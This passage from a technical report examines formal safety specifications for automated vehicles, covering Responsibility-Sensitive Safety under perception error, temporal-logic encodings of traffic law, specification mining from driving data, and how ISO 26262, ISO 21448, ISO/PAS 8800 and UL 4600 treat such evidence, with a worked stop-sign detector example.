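| Front car at 15 m/s (correct) | 54.1 m | dangerous, so the rear car must respond |
| Front car at 18 m/s | 47.9 m | safe |
| No front car | none | no rule applies |

Overestimating the front car's speed by 3 m/s shortens the required gap by 6.2 m, or about 2 m for each meter per second. The actual gap is 4.1 m too short, but the rear car computes that it has 2.1 m to spare. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds exactly as the rule allows, the rear car hits it at 5.7 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it assumes the front car is traveling at 18 m/s when its actual speed is 15 m/s.

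RSS considers each pair of cars separately. If the front car is missing from the module's output, it belongs to no pair, so the formula has no inputs for it and it imposes no constraint. The rule that decides when to brake is then vacuously satisfied, the same problem that occurs in the perception logics.

Where a building or a parked car blocks the view, RSS requires the vehicle to assume that an object may be hidden there, moving at any reasonable speed. To apply this rule, the perception module must identify which areas it cannot see. If it fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view, it reports free space, and the rule for hidden objects doesn't apply.

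The Tempe crash shows how RSS depends on perception. RSS requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who entered the road while the car was still at a safe distance, even where the car has priority. With the parameters above, a car travelling at the SUV's 19.7 m/s needs 66 m to stop. The rule would have required a response more than three seconds before impact if applied to the ground truth. But if applied to the Uber software's estimates, it would probably have required nothing until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first placed the woman partly in the SUV's path.

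### Mobileye's answer to perception error

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish several kinds of perception error, including missed objects, "ghosts" (objects that are not there), wrong measurements, and wrong meanings, such as the wrong color for a traffic light. They judge a measurement error by its effect on the driving decision, not by its size. In their example, a car travels at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. Misplacing that vehicle by 5 m is an error of only 3.3% of the distance, but it can move the vehicle from the roadside into the lane. The car must brake at 3 m/s² or more if the vehicle is in the lane, but doesn't need to brake hard if it is at the roadside. They therefore measure sideways position in lane widths.

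They expect reasonable measurement errors to cause few dangerous mistakes, because a car that drives comfortably stays well clear of the limits. This is plausible on an open road but less so in dense traffic or just after another car has cut in, when the rule matters most.

For misses and ghosts, they set a target of one dangerous mistake in 10⁹ hours. Testing a whole system to that level would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, so they propose three subsystems that use different technologies and vote. The system misses a danger only if at least two of them do. If each fails with probability *p* per hour, and any two fail together at most *c* times as often as independent subsystems would, the probability of a miss or a ghost is at most

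6 × c × p²

For p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Each subsystem then needs only on the order of 10⁵ hours of test data.

The bound meets the target only if *c* is at most about 1.7. If one subsystem misses just 1% of the dangers that another misses, *c* is 1,000 and the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁷, 600 times the target. Checking that *c* is close to 1 would require counting joint failures that should occur about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing the assumption would take more data than the assumption saves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support the assumption with a physical argument that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but makes cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. This is a good reason to combine different sensors, but it isn't enough to establish a value for *c*.

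### The rule in signal temporal logic

The original paper states RSS in equations of motion. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that without a logic nobody can derive the rules' consequences, and restates them in deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission. For monitoring a trace, signal temporal logic is enough. Let *danger* mean that the gap is at most d_min, let *onset* be true at the moment danger begins, and let *a* now be the rear car's acceleration at each moment. The rule for the rear car becomes

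G ( onset → ¬( danger U[0,0.5] (danger ∧ a > 3) ) ∧ ¬( danger U[0.5,∞) (danger ∧ moving ∧ a > −4) ) )

Each negated "until" rules out one unsafe response while the danger lasts. In the first half second, the car must not accelerate at more than 3 m/s². After that, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more while it is still moving. Under the simpler formula G(gap > d_min), the rear car would be at fault whenever another driver cut in front of it.

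Hasuo describes a safety score that works like the robustness degree of the distance condition. In the example with the misread speed, a monitor would have to require a margin of more than 6.2 m for its verdict to apply to the true gap.

He also defines a whole drive as compliant if, at every moment, either the safety condition of some rule holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while that rule's condition held. A compliant drive has no collisions, provided the assumptions about other road users hold. But following, cutting in and crossing each need their own rule and proof, and the guarantee is lost at any moment that no rule covers.

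Proving that a complex planner always complies is very hard, so Hasuo recommends letting it drive only while a safety condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response. Engineers then don't need to verify the planner, but they still need to trust perception, because the switch depends on the gap and speed that perception reports.

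### Writing traffic law as formulas

RSS interprets a general duty of care. Other researchers translate the statutes themselves. In 2020, Maierhofer and colleagues formalized German rules for interstate highways in temporal logic. Their rule on following distance has, in simplified form, this structure:

G ( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬recent_cut_in → gap ≥ d_safe )

The ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle has just cut in. The exception gives the driver a short time to restore the gap after the other vehicle has closed it. All four predicates depend on perception, and *recent_cut_in* also requires a tracker that keeps the other vehicle's identity through a lane change.

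Translating a whole traffic code by hand takes a lot of work. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, had language models do it for Virginia's driving code, whose sections average 273 words. Their program, NeuroSTAR, works in a loop:

1. Two language models, each at two settings for randomness, write a formula for the section. They may use only a fixed list of 352 basic propositions, which another model had compiled from the code.
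2. Software turns the four formulas into automata and finds short traces on which they disagree.
3. A language model judges whether the law permits each of these traces, and the generators revise their formulas accordingly.

The loop ends when the formulas are stable and close enough in meaning. Without the loop, the four generators produced equivalent formulas for only 25% of the Virginia sections, compared with 87% for a set of short instructions to robots.

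Of 108 sections, 107 led to a final formula, and one of those formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human raters looked at one of the shortest traces that the formula rejects and decided whether the trace broke the law. It did in 89 cases (84%). Every correct formula passes this test, but some incorrect ones pass too.

The section on emergency vehicles shows how. Drivers must move to the edge of the road "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", stop, and stay there until the emergency vehicle has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. With shorter names, the formula is

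G ( ambulance ∧ ¬officer → F ( pulled_over ∧ ( (pulled_over U released) ∨ G pulled_over ) ) )

where *ambulance* means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, and *released* means that this is no longer the case or that an officer is directing traffic. Saha and colleagues present it as a good example, and its treatment of the exception and of "until" is careful. But "eventually" has no deadline. A driver who blocks an ambulance for a mile and parks at the roadside an hour later satisfies the formula, because by then *pulled_over* and *released* are both true. The raters' test can't reveal this, since it examines a trace that the formula rejects, and the problem lies in one that it accepts.

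### Aggressive, reckless, obstructing

Saha and colleagues found that the most common obstacle was missing vocabulary. Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of conduct, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR's formula for it is

G ( ¬ego_aggressive_driving )

This formula has exact semantics but specifies almost nothing, because the whole meaning of the law is inside one undefined proposition. Distances in feet and speeds in miles per hour often disappeared in the same way. A better list of propositions would fix much of this, since the section of the law itself specifies the conduct it forbids.

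"Obstructing" is harder to formalize. German law forbids driving so slowly, without good reason, that one obstructs the flow of traffic. A formula could require a vehicle with a free lane ahead and traffic behind it to drive at some minimum speed, but the law does not give that speed. No one can list every good reason, either. Heavy spray is probably one, and so is a strange noise from the engine. A vehicle might also slow down because its perception module is unsure what lies ahead. The question of whether that is a good reason did not arise in this form with human drivers.

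Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that "reasonable care" follows social norms, which change over time and are clarified by courts case by case. RSS replaces the phrase with numerical parameters such as ρ and b_max. This makes the duty checkable but fixes one interpretation, and a court may later prefer another.

### Putting uncertainty into the rule

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues object in *PURSS* (2020) that RSS "assumes perfect perception". Their extension, perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS, replaces each reported value with a range that should contain the true value at a chosen confidence level. The vehicle may take only actions that are safe for every state in that range. If the front car's reported speed is 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the range is 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. The vehicle must keep the safe distance for the lowest speed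 in the range, because that distance is the longest.

The method treats classes in the same way. If the module can't tell whether an object is a moving vehicle or a stationary obstacle, it reports a "lane obstruction", and the vehicle acts as if either were possible. Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, derives example requirements for a perception module from this hierarchy:

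| What the module must get right | Accuracy | Tolerated probability of error | Share of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether something obstructs the lane | distance within 5 cm | 10⁻⁹ | 100% |
| Whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle | distance within 25 cm, speed within 0.5 m/s | 10⁻⁴ | 90% |

Detecting an obstruction is a simpler task than measuring speed, but it has the stricter requirement. In the 54.1 m example, a speed error of 0.5 m/s changes the safe distance by less than a meter, whereas missing the obstruction removes the constraint. Czarnecki also concluded that engineers could not yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires.

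PURSS depends on the module's confidence being calibrated, so that a 95% range contains the true value 95% of the time. It also needs a reported object to which the range applies, so if a detector confidently reports no object, the rule has no range to widen.

An offline test can catch that failure. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes computing the actions that RSS permits twice, once from the module's output and once from a reference system's. Every action permitted under the module's output should also be permitted under the reference. If the module misses the front car, RSS permits actions that it would forbid under the reference, so the module fails the test. The misread speed of 18 m/s fails at a gap of 50 m for the same reason. A reading of 12 m/s passes because it only makes the car more cautious. A ghost object that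 makes the car brake hard unnecessarily also passes, so false alarms need a separate limit.

### What the caution costs

Suppose the module in the 54.1 m example reports 18 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s. The required gap grows with the confidence that engineers ask for:

| Front speed the rule assumes | Required gap | Time gap at 20 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 m/s, the reported value | 47.9 m | 2.4 s |
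| 15 m/s, two standard deviations lower | 54.1 m | 2.7 s |
| 9 m/s, six standard deviations lower | 63.1 m | 3.2 s |
| 0, a stationary car | 68.2 m | 3.4 s |

Six standard deviations correspond to a risk of about one in a billion, if errors follow a normal distribution that far out. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) have engineers set the risk threshold explicitly. Their method then limits the probability that the vehicle needs a larger safety envelope than the one it uses.

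RSS is cautious even with perfect perception. For two cars at 30 m/s, the parameters used here require a gap of 83 m, while Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that ordinary highway drivers often keep much less than 45 m. Czarnecki also finds that RSS is more conservative than human drivers, for example when negotiating a merge. Other drivers will move into an 83 m gap, and each time the car has to drop back. Salay and colleagues leave the balance between safety and progress to future work.

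If perceptual uncertainty is large enough, a controller cannot be made safe by making it more cautious. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) automates the step from a controller that assumes perfect perception to one that tolerates a stated error. In its small example, a heater must keep a pool between 30 and 40 °C, using a thermometer that may be wrong by up to 3 °C. If the thermometer reads 29 °C, the original controller may heat the water by up to 11 °C, which would bring it to 43 °C if the true temperature were 32 °C. Because the true temperature can be anything from 26 to 32 °C, the safe choice is to heat the water by between 4 and 8 °C. If the possible error is more than 5 °C, the range of true temperatures is wider than the permitted range, and no setting is safe for all of them. Engineers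 then need a better sensor or a weaker requirement.

Driving has the same limit. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* warns that allowing for the worst case in RSS can greatly restrict what a vehicle may do, and that in some situations safety can't be guaranteed. A road surface that changes while the car is braking is particularly difficult to handle. If the rear car in the 54.1 m example can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4, it needs a gap of 73.4 m. If it is following at 54.1 m when it reaches a patch of ice, it is already too close, unless its perception module recognized the ice in time.

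## Learning specifications from recorded driving data

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) fixes the form of a following-distance rule, but someone still has to choose its numbers, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. Recorded driving is an obvious source. Engineers use recordings for three tasks: to fit the numbers in a formula whose form they have already chosen, to learn the form as well, or to find the recordings that match a given formula. Fitting or learning a formula is known as specification mining. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 methods for signal temporal logic (STL) alone.

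### Fitting the numbers in a template

*Parametric identification of temporal properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) introduced parametric STL, in which letters can stand for thresholds and time limits. For example, G(gap ≥ *c*) is a template with one parameter, *c*. The template's validity domain for a recording is the set of values of *c* for which the recording satisfies the formula.

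Suppose the smallest gaps in four drives are 6.1, 7.4, 5.2 and 8.0 m. All four drives satisfy the template "the gap is always at least *c* metres" for any *c* up to 5.2. Engineers choose the tightest value, *c* = 5.2, because a value such as 0 would rule out almost nothing. If a fifth driver tailgates at 1.8 m, the tightest value drops to 1.8, and later careful drives can't raise it because it is the minimum over all recordings. Engineers could discard the 1% of drives with the smallest gaps, but the gap alone doesn't show whether the driver was careless or another car had just cut in.

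Four drives are also very few. If a new drive is exchangeable with them, as conformal prediction assumes, it has a one in five chance of having the smallest gap and breaking the rule.

When a template has two parameters, there is often no single tightest formula. The template G F[0,T] (gap ≥ c) requires a gap below c to recover to at least c within T seconds. In the earlier trace, with true gaps of 9, 7, 4.5 and 6 m at half-second intervals, T = 0 gives c = 4.5 and T = 0.5 gives c = 6. Neither formula is stricter than the other, so an engineer has to decide whether a larger gap or a faster recovery matters more.

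A trace that satisfies this template also satisfies it for any smaller *c* and any longer *T*, so the search can determine the result for a whole rectangle of (*c*, *T*) values with one check. If a simulator is available, a program can also test its own result by proposing a tight formula, searching for a simulated run that violates it, adding that run to the data, and repeating until it finds no violation.

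### Learning from good driving alone

Engineers can't safely provoke violations on a real road, and most recordings contain only acceptable driving. *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool for learning specifications from such recordings.

Choosing the parameters with the highest robustness degree doesn't work, because it favors weak formulas. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a car slows to a speed of 8 within six seconds of starting a turn, and the template requires the speed to fall to α or less in that time. The robustness degree is 0 for α = 8 and 992 for α = 1000, a limit that no car could break. TeLEx therefore replaces each predicate's margin *r* with

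1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where β controls how sharply the score peaks. With β = 10, the scores are:

| α | Margin *r* | TeLEx score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.72 |
| 8.25 | 0.25 | 2.23 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The score is negative if the trace violates the formula and highest if the trace only just satisfies it. Because the score changes smoothly, a program can follow its gradient to the best value, which made the search 30 to 100 times faster than a method that doesn't use the gradient.

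Jha and colleagues tried TeLEx on 221 seconds of real driving in California. One template limits the speed whenever the steering angle is more than 0.2 in either direction. TeLEx set the limit at 22.01, just 0.004 above the highest speed recorded at those angles. Jha and colleagues suggest that rules learned from good human driving could be enforced on automated vehicles, but the recording doesn't show whether a speed of 23 would have been dangerous.

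Some rules are harder to learn without examples of unacceptable driving. On a graph of speed and gap, a rule such as "the gap must be at least *a* times the speed plus *b*" accepts every point on one side of a line, a region called a half-plane. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) cites a 1987 result that half-planes cannot be learned from positive examples alone. Many lines with different slopes can pass just below the recorded points, and only examples of unacceptable driving would show which is right.

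### Learning the structure of a rule

Labels make the problem easier because the rule no longer has to be loose enough to include the tailgater. If someone marks the drive at 1.8 m and another at 4.0 m as unacceptable, any *c* above 4.0 and up to 5.2 separates the good drives from the bad ones.

With labeled examples, a program can also learn a formula's structure by building a decision tree. Each node contains a small formula that splits the recordings into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Suppose that G(gap ≥ 5) is the best first split, but that the recordings which violate it include both tailgating and ordinary traffic jams. A second node, G(speed ≤ 2), can separate those. The tree then translates into

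G(gap ≥ 5) ∨ G(speed ≤ 2)

The usual method for learning a decision tree chooses one split at a time. *Learning Optimal Signal Temporal Logic Decision Trees for Classification* (2024) instead optimizes the whole tree at once for high accuracy with few nodes.

Labeling driving data takes time. For *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), a student spent four days labeling driving behaviors in nuScenes, which contains 5.5 hours of driving. In *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (2026), Mell, Bastani and colleagues start with a handful of labeled trajectories and ask the user for more labels only when several formulas still fit. A simplified example uses the template "speed at least *a*, then at least *b*". A car driving at 0.5 and then 0.8 should match, and a car driving at 0.9 and then 0.6 should not. These two labels restrict *a* to at most 0.5,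 and *b* to above 0.6 and at most 0.8.

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns both the structure and the thresholds of rules without any examples of bad driving. It uses more than 100 hours of human driving from the nuPlan dataset and 83 hand-designed predicates, such as "within the speed limit". A network of gates chooses between "always" and "eventually" and between "and" and "or", and training adjusts the gates and thresholds until the recorded drives score highly. When high scores were the only goal, the program learned only trivial rules that are always true. In a test on car-following, gradually tightening the thresholds and favoring "and" over "or" eliminated these trivial rules.

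The learned rules were then used to choose among 15 candidate paths in simulated driving. The table gives overall scores from 0 to 1 for safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort.

| Method of choosing a path | Other cars repeat their recorded movements | Other cars react |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Rules written by experts | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.81 |

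In 18 comparisons, covering nine types of situation in both settings, the learned rules beat the expert rules 11 times, tied four times and lost three times. The advantage is small, but the learned rules needed much less manual tuning. The test supplied the other cars' actual paths for the next four seconds, so it does not show how well the rules work when perception or prediction is wrong.

FLoRA could not have learned the running requirement, because its formulas have no "until" operator. Xiong and colleagues argue that "eventually" and "always" can replace it, but their replacement also restricts what happens after the awaited event. Bartocci and colleagues describe formulas with "until" as quite hard to mine.

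### Searching recordings for a scenario

When a perception module fails in a simulated scenario, engineers want to know whether it also fails on real images of the same situation. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) find such images by matching their labels against a Scenic program. An image matches if the program could have generated its labels. Each object in the program must correspond to a different labeled object, but the image may contain extra objects. To test a pairing of program objects with labeled ones, a solver checks positions and headings one at a time and rejects the pairing at the first impossible value. For example, if the program places a car 4 to 10 m ahead of the test vehicle, a labeled car outside that range rules out the pairing.

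The experiment used five scenarios and 700 nuScenes images with at most four objects each, and three people searched the same images. The program found all 49 matches on which the three people agreed, plus 20 more. Twelve of these were real matches that the people had missed. The other eight were false matches caused by wrong labels, such as a pedestrian on the sidewalk who was labeled as being in the intersection. In total, 61 of the program's 69 matches were correct (88%). The program took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario, while the people needed about an hour for all five. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of objects, because it may have to try every pairing.

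Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the method to behavior over time in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, and found it more accurate and orders of magnitude faster than commercial vision-language models. However, a match means only that the program permits the recorded behavior. In their example, a car changes lanes when it comes within a random distance, between 1 and 15 m, of a stationary car. At 10 m, the program allows the car either to change lanes or to continue, so a recording with no lane change can also match.

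Both methods need labels. Fainekos and colleagues want to search a perception module's own output instead, which avoids labeling by hand. In the notation of Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, the query

F ∃a@x. ( C(a) = pedestrian ∧ X ∀c. (c ≠ a) )

finds recordings in which a reported pedestrian is missing from the next frame. It can't find pedestrians whom the module never reported.

In 2026, *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* combined temporal logic with scene graphs built from video. Its formula for a vehicle cutting in from the right is, with shorter names,

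beside ∧ ( beside U ( entering ∧ ( entering U ( ahead ∧ F ¬ahead ) ) ) )

The other vehicle must first drive in the lane to the right, then move partly into the test vehicle's path, then be directly ahead and close. This last phase must end before the clip does, so a cut-in still in progress when the clip stops does not count.

The method searched 850 recordings of 15 seconds each from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. The table gives F1 scores for finding each event and identifying the right vehicle.

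| Information in the scene graph | Cut-in from the right | Following within 30 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera images only | 0.327 | 0.238 |
| Camera images, annotated positions and speeds | 0.813 | 0.423 |
| Camera images, annotations and a lane map | 0.855 | 0.607 |

The dataset has no scenario labels, so the study computed the correct answers from the same annotations and maps that it added to the scene graphs. The higher scores therefore mainly show how well the software matched objects in the images to those annotations. The camera-only scores are a better guide to performance on ordinary dashcam video, although the camera-only version assumed every road has three lanes, with the test vehicle in the middle one.

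Tracking caused many of the errors. The tracker split 34% of the annotated tracks into pieces, and a formula about one vehicle can fail when that vehicle's ID changes partway through. Ignoring which vehicle was involved raised the best score for following from 0.607 to 0.802.

The study also searched for stopped school buses with their stop signs extended, using a vision-language model to read the signs. The search found all seven recordings that contained one but also flagged seven of the 850 that didn't. Its balanced accuracy was 0.996, yet half of its matches were false. At the same false-positive rate, a search through a million recordings would produce about 8,000 false matches.

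### What drivers did and what they should do

FLoRA almost always learned the rule

¬within_speed_limit → F overtaking

The program by Xiong and colleagues learned that a plan may exceed the speed limit only if it overtakes another vehicle at some point. This rule probably describes the recorded drivers accurately. As a requirement, it would allow a car to speed for the whole plan because of one overtaking maneuver, and speed limits generally apply to overtaking cars too. Where overtaking was rare, the program sometimes learned a plain speed limit instead. Xiong and colleagues treat every recorded drive as correct behavior, so the program cannot learn that some drivers were breaking the law. More data would not solve this problem, because it would only show more accurately how people drive, including how often they speed.

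When a perception module produces the recorded data, its errors can also distort the learned specification. In the earlier trace, the module reported a gap of 6 m when the true gap was 4.5 m, so fitting G(gap ≥ *c*) to the reported gaps gives *c* = 6 even though the driver came closer. A false detection 1 m ahead would instead lower *c* to 1.

Learning requirements for the module from its own output is worse still. If the template "every pedestrian is detected within *T* seconds" is fitted to the module's record, the tightest value is always T = 0, because each pedestrian first appears in the record when the module detects her. Pedestrians the module missed or found late don't affect the result. Similarly, a limit on class changes fitted to the logs of the Tempe crash would accept the repeated changes that disrupted path prediction. Human labels avoid this circularity, but they contain errors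 too, as the inconsistencies in KITTI show.

One remedy is for an expert to review each learned formula before anyone uses it as a requirement. Bartocci and colleagues define mining as inferring "likely system properties", and its uses include finding bugs and completing outdated specifications. Surprising results are therefore useful during review. An engineer who sees a minimum gap of 1.8 m can trace it to the tailgater, and one who reads the speeding rule can delete it. Reviewing formulas is easier than inspecting a neural network, but FLoRA's full set has 124 rules. A reviewer may also fail to notice that a rule is missing if the recordings never included the situation it should cover.

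Engineers can also take the template from a source that states what drivers should do, such as the legal texts covered by *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), and use driving data only to set its numbers. Those numbers still need separate justification. For example, a gap of 5.2 m is dangerously short at highway speed, even if every recorded driver kept at least that distance.

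Mining is better suited to assumptions than to requirements. How hard other cars brake is an empirical question, and the answer determines b_max in RSS, which IEEE 2846 leaves unspecified. Extreme behavior belongs in the data for such an assumption because the vehicle has to cope with it. If engineers set the limit at the hardest braking in 999 exchangeable recordings, the probability that the next recording exceeds it is at most 1 in 1,000.

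The recordings also have to include the conditions in which the assumption will apply. The scene-graph search found 1,304 episodes of car-following in Argoverse 2, none of them on snow or ice. Those episodes cannot be used to estimate how weakly a car may brake on an icy road, the value that made a 54.1 m gap too short in the RSS example.

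## Formal specifications as evidence under safety standards

A formula helps a carmaker only if the vehicle's safety assessors accept it as evidence. Such evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its use. Four documents are especially relevant to automated vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI, and UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles.

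### What the four standards ask for

ISO 26262 sorts hazards into automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an airbag that deploys without reason as an example of level D. The software part of the standard (ISO, 2018) rates methods for each level.

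| Method | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describing the design in natural language | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Describing it in semi-formal notation, such as UML diagrams | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Describing it in formal notation | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |
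| Formal verification of software units | no recommendation | no recommendation | recommended | recommended |
| Tests based on requirements | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |

Formal methods are not mandatory at any level and never get the top rating. Engineers must choose and justify a suitable combination of methods, which may include methods that are not on the list. The first edition, which Salay and Czarnecki assessed for machine learning, already included formal verification as an option.

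These ratings apply to describing and checking software designs, and the standard explicitly excludes a system's nominal performance. A detector that misses some pedestrians in low sun has not malfunctioned under the standard if its code runs as designed.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. The current software part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), has been marked "to be revised" since 2025. A 12-week vote on a draft of the hardware part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, opened on October 14, 2026. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions predicted that the new edition would be released in 2027 and would tailor Part 6 to machine learning.

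A detector that misses pedestrians in low sun falls under ISO 21448:2022. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers must assess the remaining risk whenever a hazard could injure someone and the driver might not be able to prevent it, even if ISO 26262 assigns the function no integrity level. Engineers then set acceptance criteria, such as the function being no riskier than a competent human driver, and turn these into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

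ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project and contains few detailed rules. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, to prescribe what a product or process must look like. Clause 9 covers how to derive safety requirements for AI, including how to define the inputs a system must handle and how to choose metrics and thresholds.

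Hawkins (2025) lists the main obligations in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for BSI, the British standards body. Engineers must trace each refined requirement to its source, such as a vehicle-level safety requirement or a possible cause of failure. They must also report any part of the input space where the system does not meet its requirements. Every test needs pass/fail criteria. A temporal formula could supply these, but none of the listed obligations mentions formal notation or formal verification.

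UL 4600 explicitly covers problems of neural networks, such as vulnerability to manipulated inputs, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026). The paper's comparison of standards does not show whether UL 4600 or ISO 21448 mentions formal notation.

| Standard | Required | Recommended | Permitted | Left open |
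| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262-6:2018 | A suitable combination of methods, with reasons | Formal notation for software design at all levels; formal verification at C and D | Formal verification at A and B; unlisted methods | How well a fault-free detector performs |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Assessment of the risk that remains without any fault | Component targets derived from the vehicle's risk target | Qualitative or quantitative acceptance criteria | How to derive the component targets |
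| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Traceable requirements, pass/fail criteria, a report of where requirements fail | Deriving requirements from safety analysis and from failures in operation | Formal proofs alongside tests, as in Hawkins's example | The notation for requirements, in the obligations that Hawkins lists |
| UL 4600 | Rigorous justification of safety claims | – | – | – |

### A stop-sign detector

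Hawkins applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that uses a YOLO network to find traffic signs in camera images. The safety analysis starts from the number of stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and leads to three safety requirements (SR). Hawkins refines these into two machine learning requirements (MLR) and five data requirements (DR).

| | Requirement | Can it be written formally? |
| --- | --- | --- |
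| SR1 | The component detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 m | Yes, as a share of frames, using ground truth |
| SR2 | A limit on false detections | Only after choosing what it means |
| SR3 | Detected stop signs are within 1.2 m of their true position | Yes: G ( detected → error ≤ 1.2 m ) |
| MLR1 | Mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs is at least 0.90 | Yes, but about a set of images, not a trace |
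| MLR2 | MLR1 holds across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage | Yes, once it is clear whether every combination has to pass separately |
| DR1 | Images are sufficiently representative of the vehicle's camera | Not until someone defines "sufficiently" |
| DR2 | All signs in the images are in use on UK roads | Yes, using the official list |
| DR3 | Each box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | Yes, if the sign's true outline is known |
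| DR4 | Every sign has the same number of samples | Yes, as an equation |
| DR5 | Samples cover every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Yes, using a list of viable combinations |

SR2 shows why formal notation would help. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This probably means that it must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames. But it could also mean that it must not report a sign with more than 99% confidence, or even that it may raise a false alarm in up to 99% of frames. Writing "P(report, given no sign) < 0.01" specifies the first meaning. It also makes the number easier to judge. At 25 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every four seconds on average.

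SR1 does not specify how to pool the frames. A car at 20 m/s covers 80 m in four seconds, or 100 frames. If the 95% applies to each sign, the component may miss the sign in five frames per approach. If it applies to all frames together, the component could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still pass.

MLR1 combines the three safety requirements into a single number, and Hawkins notes that engineers have to justify the threshold. Writing the inference from MLR1 to the safety requirements formally shows that it doesn't hold for SR1. A detector that finds 90% of the signs in the test images and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, which satisfies MLR1, but SR1 requires it to find 95%.

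To support SR3, the check must show that every box with enough overlap with the true box is within the 1.2 m limit. The proposed check would show only the converse, that a box with too little overlap violates the limit. Suppose the vehicle estimates a sign's distance from its size in the image. A box that is 10% too wide and 10% too tall still has an overlap score (intersection over union) of 1/1.21, or about 0.83, but places a sign 80 m away at about 73 m.

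A program could also find problems in the dataset. Hawkins merges some wildlife warning signs into one class because there were too few images of them. This balances the classes, but DR4 asks for equal numbers of each sign. For DR5, the conditions in MLR2 have 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 classes in every combination would take 74,304 images, and the original dataset has 52,000. Hawkins adds synthetic images, and some combinations may not be viable.

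The evidence comes from a verification dataset compiled by people who did not develop the model, and from DeepCert, a method that Hawkins says provides both test and formal verification evidence. The chosen model keeps an mAP of at least 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. If fog on the road can exceed that level, engineers have to report the limit under ISO/PAS 8800.

However, a curve of mAP against haze looks like a test result rather than a proof, and the original DeepCert paper is about image classifiers, not detectors. The haze scale must also be matched to real fog, because MLR2 includes "high" fog. Hawkins wants the component to do at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, and checking this would require measured human thresholds like those of Hu and colleagues.

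Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, derived nine requirements for a module that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. Several translate directly into temporal logic. For example, if the module's confidence falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 ms:

G ( confidence < 0.80 → F≤0.1 safe_state_requested )

Another of their requirements combines 99% accuracy with at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications per second, a system makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy allows 1,800 of them to be wrong. The ten-hour limit is 1,800 times stricter and makes the percentage redundant, unless a long run of wrong results counts as one false classification.

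### Getting from the vehicle's target to the component's

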